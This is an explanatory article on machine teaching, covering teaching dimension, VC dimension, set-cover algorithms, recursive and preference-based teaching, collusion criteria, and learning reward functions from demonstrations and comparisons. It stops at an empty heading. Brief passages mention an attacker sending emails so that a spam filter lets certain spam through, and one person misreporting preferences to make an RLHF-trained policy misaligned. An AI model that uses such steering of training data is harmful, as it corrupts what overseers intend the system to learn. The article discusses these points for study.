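# Machine teaching: how a teacher chooses the best examples, and what this means for teaching an AI a reward function

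## What a teacher adds to learning from examples

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data for a learner when the teacher already knows what the learner should learn. In ordinary machine learning, a program receives examples and looks for a model that fits them, whereas in machine teaching the teacher starts with the model and looks for examples, preferably few, that will lead the learner to it. Teacher and learner can each be a person or a program. Much of the mathematics goes back to *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992), which is about how many examples a helpful teacher needs.

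A teacher who knows the answer often can't give it to the learner directly. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who can tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones but can't put that boundary straight into a student's head, and so picks rock samples to show. It also describes an attacker who wants certain spam to get through a filter. The attacker can't edit the filter, but can send it emails to learn from. Other people know exactly what they want from a program but couldn't write it down as model parameters. People are usually in this last situation when they try to tell an AI system what to pursue.

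### A threshold on a line

A learner has to find a cut-off θ* between 0 and 1 from examples, which are numbers in that range with their correct labels. Numbers below θ* are labelled negative, and numbers from θ* upwards are labelled positive. Zhu and colleagues work out how many examples the learner needs for different ways of getting them.

In passive learning the examples arrive at random. If n numbers fall evenly over the line, neighbours lie about 1/n apart, and the cut-off could be anywhere between the largest number labelled negative and the smallest labelled positive. So the error shrinks like 1/n, and reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, or about a thousand for ε = 0.001.

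In active learning, the learner picks a number and asks for its label. A sensible learner starts with 0.5. If the label is positive, the cut-off is at or below 0.5, so the learner asks about 0.25 next. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so reaching an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) questions, or about ten for ε = 0.001.

A teacher who knows θ* needs two examples. For θ* = 0.3 and the same accuracy, the teacher shows 0.2995 as a negative and 0.3005 as a positive, and any learner that fits both labels must put its cut-off between them. Two examples are also enough for an error of a millionth if the teacher places them closer together.

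It is worth seeing where the saving comes from, because the teacher doesn't get around the need for information. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, count it in bits, where halving the set of possibilities is worth one bit. A learner that picks its own question can't know the answer in advance. If a fraction m of the possibilities would survive one answer and 1 − m the other, the learner gains on average

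H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

bits, which is never more than one and reaches one only for an even split. Narrowing the line to a thousandth of its length takes log₂(1000), or just under ten bits, hence the ten questions. The teacher's two examples deliver the same ten bits very unevenly. If all cut-offs are equally likely at the start, the negative example at 0.2995 rules out 30 per cent of the line and is worth about half a bit. The positive one at 0.3005 then rules out nearly everything that remains, which is worth about nine and a half. A learner could have asked about 0.3005 itself, but without knowing θ* that would be a terrible question: the reply would almost always be "negative" and would tell it next to nothing.

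The threshold example makes both active learning and teaching look more effective than they usually are. Yinglun Zhu (2023) points out in *Interactive Machine Learning* that reductions this large in the number of examples, compared with random selection, typically appear only for fairly simple sets of candidates and under favourable assumptions about noise in the labels. The teacher's pair of examples works because the teacher may use any number on the line, however close to the cut-off.

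### Concepts, version spaces and the VC dimension

The table below shows a finite version of the same problem, with three *instances* (the things to classify) in a row. Each instance gets a *label*, here + or −. A *concept* is a rule that labels every instance, and a *concept class* is the set of concepts the learner considers possible. The class in the table has four concepts, one for each place where the cut-off could fall.

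| Concept | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Smallest teaching set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | + | + | + | x₁ is + |
| c₁ | − | + | + | x₁ is −, x₂ is + |
| c₂ | − | − | + | x₂ is −, x₃ is + |
| c₃ | − | − | − | x₃ is − |

Suppose the target is c₂. A *consistent learner* keeps every concept that agrees with all the examples so far, and these concepts form its *version space*. After the example "x₁ is −", the version space is c₁, c₂ and c₃. Adding "x₃ is +" reduces it to c₁ and c₂, so the learner still can't identify the target after seeing two of the three possible examples. The pair "x₂ is −, x₃ is +" would have left only c₂. A set of examples that rules out every concept except the target is a *teaching set*. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest concepts, which is two for this class.

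Goldman and Kearns require a teaching set to work for every consistent learner. Without a rule like this, the teacher and learner could agree beforehand that showing x₁ with any label means c₂, and the examples would serve as a private code.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich a concept class is. It is the size of the largest set of instances that the class can label in every possible way. In the table, any single instance gets a + from one concept and a − from another, but no pair of instances gets all four combinations, because a + never comes before a −. So the VC dimension is 1. Adding a fifth concept that labels the three instances +, −, − raises the VC dimension to 2, because x₁ and x₂ then show all four combinations. It can't be 3, since labelling three instances in every way takes eight concepts. The teacher also now needs a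 second example to identify c₀, because "x₁ is +" fits both c₀ and the new concept.

A learner can use random examples to get within any chosen ε of the best concept in a class, with high probability, exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. The number of examples it needs then grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, as Yinglun Zhu explains, and polynomially in 1/ε.

### From concepts to rewards

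A concept sorts things into two groups. What people want from a robot or a chatbot is rarely that simple, so researchers often express it as a *reward function*, which gives a numerical score to an agent's actions in the situations where it takes them. Writing a good reward function by hand is notoriously hard, so reward learning tries to infer it from what people do and say.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses an example, simplified here, in which a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. The *state* is the square on which the robot stands. An *action* is a step to a neighbouring square. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state, and a *trajectory* is the resulting path. The agent, here the robot, looks for a policy with the highest total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting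 somewhat less.

Theoretical work mostly uses a *linear reward*. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) write it as w·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the features of taking action a in state s and w gives each feature a weight. The designer supplies the features, and the learner has to find the weights. Suppose the two features are the number of rug squares crossed and whether the goal is reached. The straight path crosses two rug squares and reaches the goal, so its features add up to (2, 1). The path around the rug has (0, 1). With weights w = (−1, 10) and no discount for later steps, the straight path scores 8 and the detour scores 10.

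In a *comparison*, a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. If the person picks the detour, the learner can conclude that the weight on rug squares is not positive, but nothing about the goal, since both paths end there. In a *demonstration*, the person carries out the task. The learner then treats the path as the best one the person could have taken, including paths that stop short of the goal, so one walk around the rug also shows that reaching the goal isn't bad.

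People slip, of course, and most methods allow for it. Jeon and colleagues model a person as more likely to choose an option the higher its reward, with a parameter β for how reliable the person is. For a comparison between trajectories A and B,

P(B over A) = exp(β r(B)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))).

With β = 1 and the scores above, the person prefers the detour 88 per cent of the time. As β grows, the choice approaches a strict constraint on w. This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is also widely used to train language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and fit it to pairs of answers that people have compared.

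Feedback of this kind rarely determines a single reward. The weights (−5, 1) agree with the walk around the rug just as well as (−1, 10) do. The choice between them doesn't matter in this room, but it does in one where the rug blocks the only way to the goal. There, with weights (−1, 10), the robot should cross two rug squares for a total of 8. With (−5, 1), it should stay where it is, because crossing would total −9. The rewards that agree with all the feedback so far make up the *feasible reward set*, which corresponds to the version space in concept learning.

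*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, calls this surplus of fitting rewards "degeneracy" and treats it as a central difficulty. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. Neither does assigning each state an arbitrary number, then adding to each step's reward the discounted number of the state it leads to and subtracting the number of the state it leaves. The ambiguity does harm only where two of the remaining rewards call for different behaviour in the intended use, as in the room with the blocked way.

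### When the person giving feedback is a teacher

All of these methods treat feedback as honest evidence about the reward. They assume that a demonstrator does roughly what is best, and that a person comparing two answers picks the one that seems better. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still describes an optimal or noisily optimal teacher as the typical assumption in the field. Mirenzi and Admoni object that preference learning treats the person as a "passive oracle" who answers whatever the learner asks, although the person is the one who knows the goal.

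People who know that a machine is learning from them may behave differently. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a person showing a robot whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is fine too, someone who just wants to get across is equally likely to take either, but someone who wants the robot to learn that grass is allowed will walk on the grass every time. An *instructive teacher* like this chooses feedback for what the learner will infer from it as well as for its direct result.

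A teacher could make learning a reward from comparisons considerably more efficient. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated learners with linear rewards of 10 to 30 dimensions and counted the comparisons needed to bring the learner's belief reasonably close to the true weights (an average cosine of 0.8). The learner needed about 1.6 comparisons per dimension when it picked them itself and about 0.8 when an ideal teacher did. For 20 dimensions, that is 32 comparisons against 16, a much smaller gain than the drop from a thousand examples to two. The simulated teacher also had exact access to the learner's belief and could build almost any comparison, which no person can do.

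The same freedom lets people steer what the AI learns. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with existing methods, one person in a group can make the learned policy substantially misaligned by reporting preferences strategically.

### What a teaching problem has to fix

To work out how many examples a teacher needs, we must first specify what the teacher knows about the learner, which data the teacher may give, and what counts as success. This applies whether the target is a cut-off or a reward.

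Zhu and colleagues describe a range of what a teacher might know about the learner. At one end, the teacher knows the learning algorithm and its settings. At the other, the teacher can only supply data and observe how well the result performs. In between, the teacher might know the type of algorithm but not a particular setting, and can probe for it by asking the learner to predict the label of a new item. The two-example lesson on the line requires only that the learner be consistent. Even that can be too much to assume, and with only two examples, a single mistake by the learner can spoil the lesson. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) note in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* that most models of teaching assume a learner that makes no reasoning errors, which is not true of people or of language models learning from a few examples.

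The rules about data can matter just as much. In the example of the line, the teacher could make up any number. A teacher who must choose from a pool of real items might find nothing nearer to 0.3 than 0.25 and 0.35, and then the learner's cut-off can be off by 0.05 or more even with the best choice. The rules also determine whether the teacher must be honest and give each example the label that the target gives it, or may lie and use any label. For rewards, the rules must specify whether the teacher gives demonstrations, comparisons or both, and whether a person might report a preference that they don't hold.

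Success can mean identifying the target exactly, which is possible in the table of four concepts. On the continuous line, no finite set of correct labels identifies the target for every consistent learner, because some gap always remains, so the teacher has to accept an error of ε. The teacher can then look for the fewest examples that reach a given error, or for the smallest error possible with a given number of examples. For rewards, the exact weights are seldom a sensible goal, because many weights lead to the same behaviour. A more useful measure is *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. By that measure, one walk around the rug is enough if the teacher only cares about the first room, but a teacher who also cares about rooms where the rug blocks the way has to show something more, such as a walk straight across it.

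## The teaching dimension and how to compute it

If TS(c) stands for the number of examples in the smallest teaching set of a concept c, the teaching dimension of a class C can be written as

TD(C) = max TS(c), over all concepts c in C.

*Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) also uses a best-case teaching dimension, which is the smallest value of TS(c), and an average-case one, which is the mean. For the four cut-offs in the earlier table, the best case is 1, the average is 1.5 and the worst case is 2. "Teaching dimension" on its own means the worst case.

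Two groups came up with the worst-case measure independently around 1990. Shinohara and Miyano, in *Teachability in Computational Learning* (1990, journal version 1991), called a teaching set a "key" and asked which classes have keys that stay reasonably small as the instances become longer and more numerous. Goldman and Kearns named the measure the "teaching dimension", and later papers usually cite their 1995 journal version. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015), credit a third group, Anthony and others, with the same idea. The definition is still in use, for example in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026).

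The teaching dimension of a finite class can't exceed |C| − 1, where |C| is the number of concepts, because the teacher can rule out the other concepts one at a time, showing for each an instance that it and the target label differently. In *Teaching Dimension*, Kuykendall (2017) gets a lower bound by counting the possible lessons. With 20 instances there are 190 pairs and four ways to label each pair, so lessons of two examples can single out at most 760 concepts. Any class with more than 760 concepts on those 20 instances has a teaching dimension of at least 3.

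### Finding the smallest teaching set

In the next table the target labels every instance +, and six rival concepts each disagree with it somewhere.

| Concept | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | + | + | + | + |
| r₁ | − | − | + | − |
| r₂ | − | − | + | + |
| r₃ | + | − | + | + |
| r₄ | − | + | − | − |
| r₅ | − | + | − | + |
| r₆ | + | + | − | + |

Each example rules out the rivals with a − in its column. "x₁ is +" rules out r₁, r₂, r₄ and r₅, "x₂ is +" rules out r₁, r₂ and r₃, "x₃ is +" rules out r₄, r₅ and r₆, and "x₄ is +" rules out only r₁ and r₄. The teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all six rivals.

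This is the *minimum set cover* problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Here the elements are the rivals, and each instance corresponds to the set of rivals it rules out. Goldman and Kearns showed that the two problems are equivalent, so a set-cover problem can also be turned into a teaching problem. Every element becomes a rival and every set becomes an instance. The target labels every instance +, and a rival labels an instance − exactly when that instance's set contains it. (If two elements belong to exactly the same sets, only one is needed.) The same translation is useful for rewards, where a demonstration rules out candidate reward functions.

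A *greedy algorithm* picks the example that rules out the most rivals, then the one that rules out the most of those left, and so on. In the table, it starts with x₁, which rules out four rivals and leaves r₃ and r₆. No single example rules out both, so the algorithm adds x₂ and then x₃, for a total of three examples. But x₂ and x₃ together rule out all six rivals, so the smallest teaching set has two examples.

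The greedy algorithm can't do much worse than this on small problems, and it's easy to see why. Suppose the smallest teaching set has k examples. At every stage, those k examples would together rule out all the rivals that are left, so at least one of them rules out a k-th of these or more. The greedy choice is at least as good. Of N rivals at the start, at most

N(1 − 1/k)^t < N e^(−t/k)

therefore remain after t steps. Once t reaches k ln N, this number is below one, which means that no rival remains. With a million rivals, ln N is about 14, so the greedy algorithm uses at most about 14 times as many examples as necessary. Shinohara and Miyano gave a bound of this kind, k(ln |C| + 1), and a running time proportional to the size of the table.

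According to algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*, the factor is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, where d is the largest number of elements in any one set. In the table, d is 4 and the factor is about 2.08, so the greedy algorithm could have used at most four examples. The factor can be larger for large problems. In an example from lecture notes by Mount (2025), the algorithm covers N elements with about (log₂ N)/2 times the minimum number of sets, which is five times the minimum for 1,024 elements.

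Finding the true minimum is harder. A pool of 1,000 examples contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, far too many to check one by one. Shinohara and Miyano proved that deciding whether a key of a given size exists is *NP-complete*, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Goldman and Kearns add that the problem remains hard even if each instance is a positive example for at most three concepts. A teacher who settles for an approximation can't expect to do much better than the greedy algorithm. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, showed that guaranteeing a set cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln N of the minimum is NP-hard for every ε above zero.

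All of this applies to arbitrary tables, but useful concepts usually have a short description and some regularity that a teacher can exploit. For example, a rule might have the form "at least k of these properties hold", where the learner doesn't know k or which of n properties count. Shinohara and Miyano showed how to teach any such rule with at most 2n examples. The teacher can find these examples in a number of steps that grows only as n², although the full table would have 2ⁿ columns.

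The calculation also depends on the learner. A lesson can leave a consistent learner with only one possible concept, but a learner that makes mistakes will reach that concept only some of the time. For such a learner, Telle and colleagues compute the probability that a given set S leads to a good enough concept, in time proportional to |C| · |S|². When the set of instances is infinite, the teaching dimension may be infinite too, and *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that for some families of classes no algorithm can always decide whether it is infinite.

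### Teaching a box

Suppose a vaccine has to stay between 2 and 8 degrees, at a humidity between 30 and 50 per cent. If temperature and humidity are both measured in whole numbers from 0 to 99, the safe conditions form a rectangle on a grid of 10,000 cells. The learner knows that the answer is one of about 25.5 million rectangles with sides parallel to the axes.

The teacher first shows two opposite corners as safe: 2 degrees with 30 per cent, and 8 degrees with 50 per cent. Any rectangle that contains both also contains everything between them, so the learner's rectangle can no longer be too small. It could still be too big. To prevent that, the teacher shows four unsafe cells, one just beyond each side:

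- 1 degree with 30 per cent
- 2 degrees with 29 per cent
- 9 degrees with 50 per cent
- 8 degrees with 51 per cent

These six examples rule out all but one of the 25.5 million rectangles, and no smaller set would. With only one safe cell, the rectangle consisting of just that cell would still fit. Each of the four sides also needs its own unsafe cell, because the cells the rectangle would add by growing one step to the left are different from those it would add by growing one step in any other direction. Goldman and Kearns extend the argument to boxes in d dimensions, whose teaching dimension is 2 + 2d however fine the grid is.

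The teaching dimension depends heavily on what else the learner considers possible. Suppose the learner thinks there may be no safe conditions. The class of boxes that Doliwa and colleagues study includes this case as an empty box. To teach this empty box, the teacher has to show that all 10,000 cells are unsafe, because if one is left out, a rectangle containing only that cell still fits the examples. Adding this one concept therefore raises the teaching dimension from 6 to 10,000, although six examples are still enough for every other concept.

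### When one concept sets the value

The same thing happens in a much simpler class. A machine has n components, at most one of which is faulty. As sets, the concepts are the n *singletons* and the empty set. To teach that component 7 is faulty, the teacher shows component 7 with the label "faulty". To teach that none is faulty, the teacher has to show all n components working, since any component left out could be the faulty one.

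The teaching dimension is therefore n, or |C| − 1, which is the highest possible value for a class of this size. The average number of examples is 2n/(n + 1), which is always below 2. For a machine with 100 components, the worst case is 100 examples and the average is 1.98.

Lee, Servedio and Wan point out in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* that many interesting classes contain all the singletons and the empty set. The teaching dimension of such a class is the number of instances, whatever else the class contains.

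The concept that takes the most examples to teach can be one that seems especially easy. Suppose a bank records ten yes/no facts about each loan applicant and wants to teach the rule "accept anyone with a guarantor". If the learner considers only rules that require certain facts to be true or false, Goldman and Kearns show how to teach this one with three examples. The teacher first shows two accepted applicants who both have guarantors but differ in all nine other facts, so none of those nine can matter. The teacher then shows a rejected applicant who is identical to the first except for having no guarantor, which shows that having a guarantor matters.

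Now suppose the learner also considers rules that join two such lists with "or". One rival rule accepts anyone with a guarantor and also anyone with one particular combination of all ten facts. There are 512 combinations without a guarantor, and each gives a different rival. Only a rejected applicant with exactly that combination can rule out the rival, so the bank needs at least 512 examples to teach a rule about a single fact.

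Goldman and Kearns noticed the underlying problem with rules of this type. A teacher can use examples to force the learner to add another list to its rule, but not to tell it how many lists there are, so the learner has to know that number beforehand.

Rules that join lists of conditions with "or" are called *DNF formulas*. Balbach (2005), in *Teaching Classes with High Teaching Dimension Using Few Examples*, showed that when two lists are allowed, the teaching dimension grows exponentially in the number of facts n, but the average over all the rules grows only linearly. Lee and colleagues extended this to rules with up to s lists, where the average is at most on the order of n times s. Their proof is simplest for rules that never require a fact to be false. Among these, almost all rules with up to s lists have exactly s, and each of those needs at most (n + 1)s examples. The bank's rule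 needs many examples because it has fewer lists than allowed, but such rules are too few to raise the average much.

The average isn't always low, though. Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues showed in *Witness sets for families of binary vectors* that it can be as high as the order of √|C|, but no higher. The average also counts every concept equally, which may not reflect what people want to teach. A bank is more likely to want to teach the rule about guarantors than a typical rule from the class, so it may face the worst case.

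### Easy to teach, hard to learn, and the reverse

The class of faulty components has a VC dimension of 1. A single component can be faulty or not, but no concept in the class has two faulty components, so no pair gets all four combinations of labels. Since n can be any number, the teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension by any amount.

Goldman and Kearns also built classes in which it is the other way round. This is their construction with four concepts:

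| Concept | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| c₁ | − | + | − | − | − | + |
| c₂ | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| c₃ | − | − | − | + | + | + |

Each of the first four instances is positive for exactly one concept. Only c₂ labels x₂ positive, for example, so "x₂ is +" is enough to teach c₂, and the teaching dimension is 1. The last two columns give each concept's number in binary, so y₁ and y₂ get all four combinations of labels and the VC dimension is 2. With 1,024 concepts, the same construction uses 1,024 identifying instances and ten binary columns, so the teaching dimension is still 1 but the VC dimension is 10. The teacher and learner don't need to agree on a code beforehand, because c₂ is the only concept consistent with "x₂ is +" and every consistent learner will therefore choose it.

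The first of these two gaps arises partly because the VC dimension concerns approximate learning, whereas a teaching set has to identify the target exactly. Someone who assumes that the machine has no faulty component is wrong about at most one of its n components, which is an excellent approximation when n is large. Shinohara and Miyano used a class much like this one to prove that some classes can be learned from a moderate number of random examples but can't be taught to every consistent learner with a moderate number of chosen ones.

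Goldman and Kearns suggest a variant in which the teacher has to rule out only concepts far from the target. In the machine example, any two concepts differ on at most two components, so a teacher who could tolerate two errors would need no examples.

Goldman and Kearns observe that a learner asking its own questions also needs, in the worst case, at least as many questions as the teaching dimension, because the answers that identify the target form a teaching set. It may need more. In the class with 1,024 name tags, a learner can find the target in ten questions by asking about the ten binary digits, whereas the teacher needs one example.

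### Removing a single concept

Removing one concept from a class lowers its VC dimension by at most one, but can lower its teaching dimension by much more. Goldman and Kearns proved that if a class C has teaching dimension |C| − k, it contains a concept whose removal leaves a class with teaching dimension at most k. In the machine example, k is 1, and without the concept "no component is faulty", one example is enough to teach any remaining concept.

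To see why this holds, let f be a concept that is hardest to teach, so its smallest teaching set has |C| − k examples. Each example in this set must rule out some concept that no other example in the set rules out, because otherwise the teacher could drop that example. Choose one such concept for each example and call it that example's *own rival*. Together, f and the own rivals make up |C| − k + 1 concepts, which leaves k − 1 others.

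Now we remove f and take any remaining concept g as the new target. The old teaching set ruled out g, so g disagrees with f on at least one instance x in that set. The teacher shows x with g's label. Every other example's own rival agrees with f on x, so this one example rules them all out. At most k concepts remain, including g, because only the own rival of x and the k − 1 others can be left. The teacher can rule out each of g's remaining competitors, of which there are at most k − 1, with one more example, so the whole lesson takes at most k examples.

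So when a teaching dimension is close to its maximum, a single concept is responsible, and the figure can be badly misleading about the rest of the class. The theorem is much weaker when the teaching dimension is far below its maximum. With the empty box included, the class of boxes has a teaching dimension of 10,000 but contains 25.5 million concepts, so k is enormous and the theorem gives no useful bound. Removing the empty box still lowers the teaching dimension to 6.

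Goldman and Kearns also use their theorem to suggest that a teacher can convey the difficult concept by first teaching an easier one and then listing the instances on which the two differ. For a machine with 100 components, the teacher would first teach that component 7 is faulty and then add that it works too. That takes two steps instead of 100 examples. A consistent learner can't follow such a lesson, because no concept fits both statements about component 7. The learner would have to treat the second statement as a correction to the first.

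An apprentice might not need even that. If a mechanic points to component 3, says that it works and ends the lesson there, the apprentice can reasonably conclude that nothing is faulty, because otherwise the mechanic would have pointed to the faulty part. The consistent learner still thinks any of the other 99 components might be faulty, just as if component 3 had been picked at random. Goldman and Kearns acknowledge that requiring success with every consistent learner makes some intuitively easy concepts extremely hard to teach. A learner could do much better by considering that someone chose its examples, provided that this doesn't become another way of agreeing on a private code.

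## Learners that know they are being taught

When the apprentice hears that component 3 works and concludes that nothing is faulty, most of the information comes from the mechanic's choice of example rather than its literal content. With 100 components and at most one fault, there are 101 possible answers, and the example rules out one. If all answers are equally likely, ruling out one provides about 0.014 bits of information, while identifying the correct answer takes about 6.7 bits.

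Several models of teaching build this kind of inference into the learner. Each model below needs no more examples in the worst case than the one before it, but it requires the teacher and learner to share more assumptions.

### Counting the examples

In *Measuring teachability using variants of the teaching dimension* (2008), Balbach considered a learner that assumes the teacher uses as few examples as possible. The learner works out the size of each concept's smallest teaching set. After seeing two examples, it therefore rejects every concept that one example would have taught, even if that concept fits both examples.

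Suppose the mechanic shows that components 3 and 8 both work. Any single fault would have taken only one example to teach, so the apprentice rules out all the single faults and concludes that nothing is faulty. Teaching that concept now takes two examples instead of 100.

A teacher who knows that the learner counts examples can shorten some lessons, a learner who knows this can expect shorter lessons, and so on. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) write this as a repeated calculation in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*. B₀(c) is the size of the smallest teaching set for a concept c. In round k, a learner that has seen a set of examples S keeps the concepts that agree with S and have B_k(c) ≥ |S|. Then B_{k+1}(c) is the size of the smallest S that leaves only c. The calculation ends when the values stop changing.

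Counting examples can't reduce the worst case to one example unless it was one already. In a class of two or more concepts, every concept needs at least one example, so a learner that has seen only one can't reject any concept on the grounds that fewer examples would have been enough to teach it.

Counting also helps less with the bank's rules. Take the rules that require certain of ten facts about an applicant to be true or false, and include the rule "accept nobody". Counting reduces the number of examples needed only for "accept nobody". A consistent learner needs 1,024 examples for that rule, one for each possible applicant, and Balbach showed that a counting learner needs 12. Each rule that fixes all ten facts can be taught with 11 examples, but no fewer: one accepted applicant and ten rejected ones, each differing from the accepted one in a single fact. After 11 rejections, some of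 these rules still fit, and the counting learner can't yet rule them out. A twelfth example eliminates them because a teacher would have needed only 11 to teach any of them.

### Easiest concepts first

Zilles and colleagues proposed *recursive teaching*, which sorts concepts into layers. The first layer contains the concepts with the smallest teaching sets. The teacher sets these aside, forms the next layer from the concepts with the smallest teaching sets relative to those remaining, and repeats this until none are left. A concept's lesson has to rule out only the other concepts in its own layer and later layers.

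The result is a *teaching plan* (c₁, S₁), …, (c_N, S_N), in which S_t is a teaching set for c_t within the smaller class {c_t, …, c_N}. The *recursive teaching dimension* (RTD) is the size of the largest teaching set in the best possible plan. Doliwa and colleagues note that always taking the easiest remaining concept gives a best possible plan.

The learner picks the last concept in the plan that agrees with the examples. This works because the lesson for a concept c rules out every concept after c, so c is the last one that fits.

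In the machine example, the first layer contains the n single faults, each with a lesson of one example. Only "nothing is faulty" remains, and its lesson is empty because no other hypothesis is left to rule out. The RTD is therefore 1 however many components there are. If the mechanic ends the lesson without showing anything, or after showing that component 3 works, the apprentice correctly concludes that nothing is faulty.

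The four cut-offs from the first table also have an RTD of 1, although their teaching dimension is 2. The first layer contains c₀, taught by "x₁ is +", and c₃, taught by "x₃ is −". The remaining concepts, c₁ and c₂, disagree only on x₂, so the label of x₂ is enough to teach either.

For the bank's rules, Zilles and colleagues proved that the RTD is 2 however many facts there are. To teach "accept anyone with a guarantor", the bank can now drop the rejected applicant from the earlier lesson and show only the two accepted ones, who have nothing in common but a guarantor. A suitable plan starts with "accept everyone", then moves to rules with one condition, then two, and so on, and ends with "accept nobody". The two applicants rule out every rule with a condition on any of the nine facts where they differ. "Accept everyone" still fits, but it comes earlier in the plan, so the learner picks the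 guarantor rule. Most people would probably make the same guess, because a helpful teacher would be unlikely to keep a fact the same in both examples if it didn't matter.

When the learner also considered rules joined by "or", the guarantor rule had 512 rivals. Zilles and colleagues study a class that contains only the guarantor rule and these rivals. The bank can teach each rival with one example, the applicant without a guarantor whom that rival accepts. The rivals therefore form the first layer. The guarantor rule comes last and needs no examples, where before it needed 512.

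In all of the bank's cases, the learner ends up with the narrowest rule that fits. Zilles and colleagues point out that choosing the narrowest rule isn't a general principle. If the bank taught whom to reject instead of whom to accept, the same lessons would call for the broadest rule. A plan worked out from the class itself may be more complicated than always choosing the narrowest rule, but it adapts to such changes.

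### A shared order of preference

Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching*, let the teacher and learner use any order of preference, as long as it has no cycles. The learner chooses the concept it prefers most among those that fit the examples. The lesson for a concept c therefore has to rule out every other concept except those the learner likes less than c. The paper compares the order to a bias the teacher knows about and can exploit.

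The vaccine example shows how much this can reduce the number of examples. Suppose the learner prefers any box to a larger box that contains it. The teacher can show just the two safe corners and leave out the four unsafe cells. Any other box that fits these examples must contain the intended one, so the learner prefers the intended one. Two corners are also enough in higher dimensions, where a consistent learner needs 2 + 2d examples. The empty box, which needed 10,000 examples, now needs none, because the learner prefers it to all others until it sees a safe cell.

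Recursive teaching could achieve the same result by putting larger boxes earlier in the plan. Gao and colleagues proved that, for any finite class, the best order of preference needs exactly as many examples as the best teaching plan.

For infinite classes, the two models can require very different numbers of examples. No finite set of examples singles out a cut-off strictly between 0 and 1, so recursive teaching has no easy concept to start with and the RTD is infinite. But if the learner prefers higher cut-offs, the teacher can teach a cut-off of 0.3 just by showing that 0.3 is positive. This rules out every cut-off above 0.3, so the learner picks 0.3, the highest one left. Gao and colleagues also showed that six examples are enough to teach a flat boundary in a space with any number of dimensions, for which the RTD is again infinite.

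### When an example becomes a code word

If learners may conclude more than the examples imply, a teacher and learner could also agree to number all the instances and concepts, and let instance 7 stand for concept 7. The teacher would still label instance 7 truthfully, but the learner would ignore the label. With 100 instances there are 161,700 possible triples, so three examples could identify any concept in a list of 161,700. The number of examples needed would then depend only on how many concepts are in the list.

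Such *collusion* is hard to rule out. Gao and colleagues observe that it has no generally accepted definition, partly because a learner that identifies a concept exactly is always decoding the examples in some sense. The usual test comes from Goldman and Mathias's *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (1993), although later papers mostly cite their 1996 version. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) calls this test the "most commonly accepted notion" of avoiding collusion.

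Write T(c) for the lesson that the teacher gives for c, and L(S) for what the learner concludes from a set of examples S. The Goldman–Mathias criterion has two parts:

- Every label in T(c) is true of c.
- L(S) = c for every S that contains T(c) and whose labels are all true of c.

The set S can be the lesson itself, so the lesson alone has to teach the learner c. It must also work if someone adds more examples consistent with c, because these are only further evidence for c.

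The numbered list fails this criterion. Suppose instance 1 stands for concept A, instance 2 stands for concept B, and A and B agree on the labels of both instances. If the learner sees both examples, the criterion requires it to answer both A and B, which is impossible. As Zilles and colleagues explain, the criterion prevents the teacher from encoding a message by leaving examples out.

Preference-based and recursive teaching both pass this test, because the lesson has already ruled out every concept that could compete with c, and further examples can't bring those concepts back. Balbach's learner also passes if it searches the examples for a complete lesson instead of just counting them. If it only counted, and someone added "component 3 works" to "component 7 is faulty", it would see two examples and reject the fault in component 7, because that fault can be taught with one.

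Zilles and colleagues also describe a model that seems reasonable but can fail. Its learner matches each example to the concepts whose smallest teaching sets contain it. Among the four cut-offs, "x₁ is −" belongs only to the teaching set for c₁, and "x₃ is +" only to the one for c₂, so either example alone could identify its concept. But both examples are true of both concepts, and a learner that sees them together has no consistent way to answer.

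Zilles and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the criterion. If a learner knows that its teacher chose every example for a purpose, an extra example can reasonably change the message. They suggest a different test: the lessons must not depend on the names or order of the instances and concepts, or on which label is + and which is −. The numbered list fails this test as well.

### No-clash teaching

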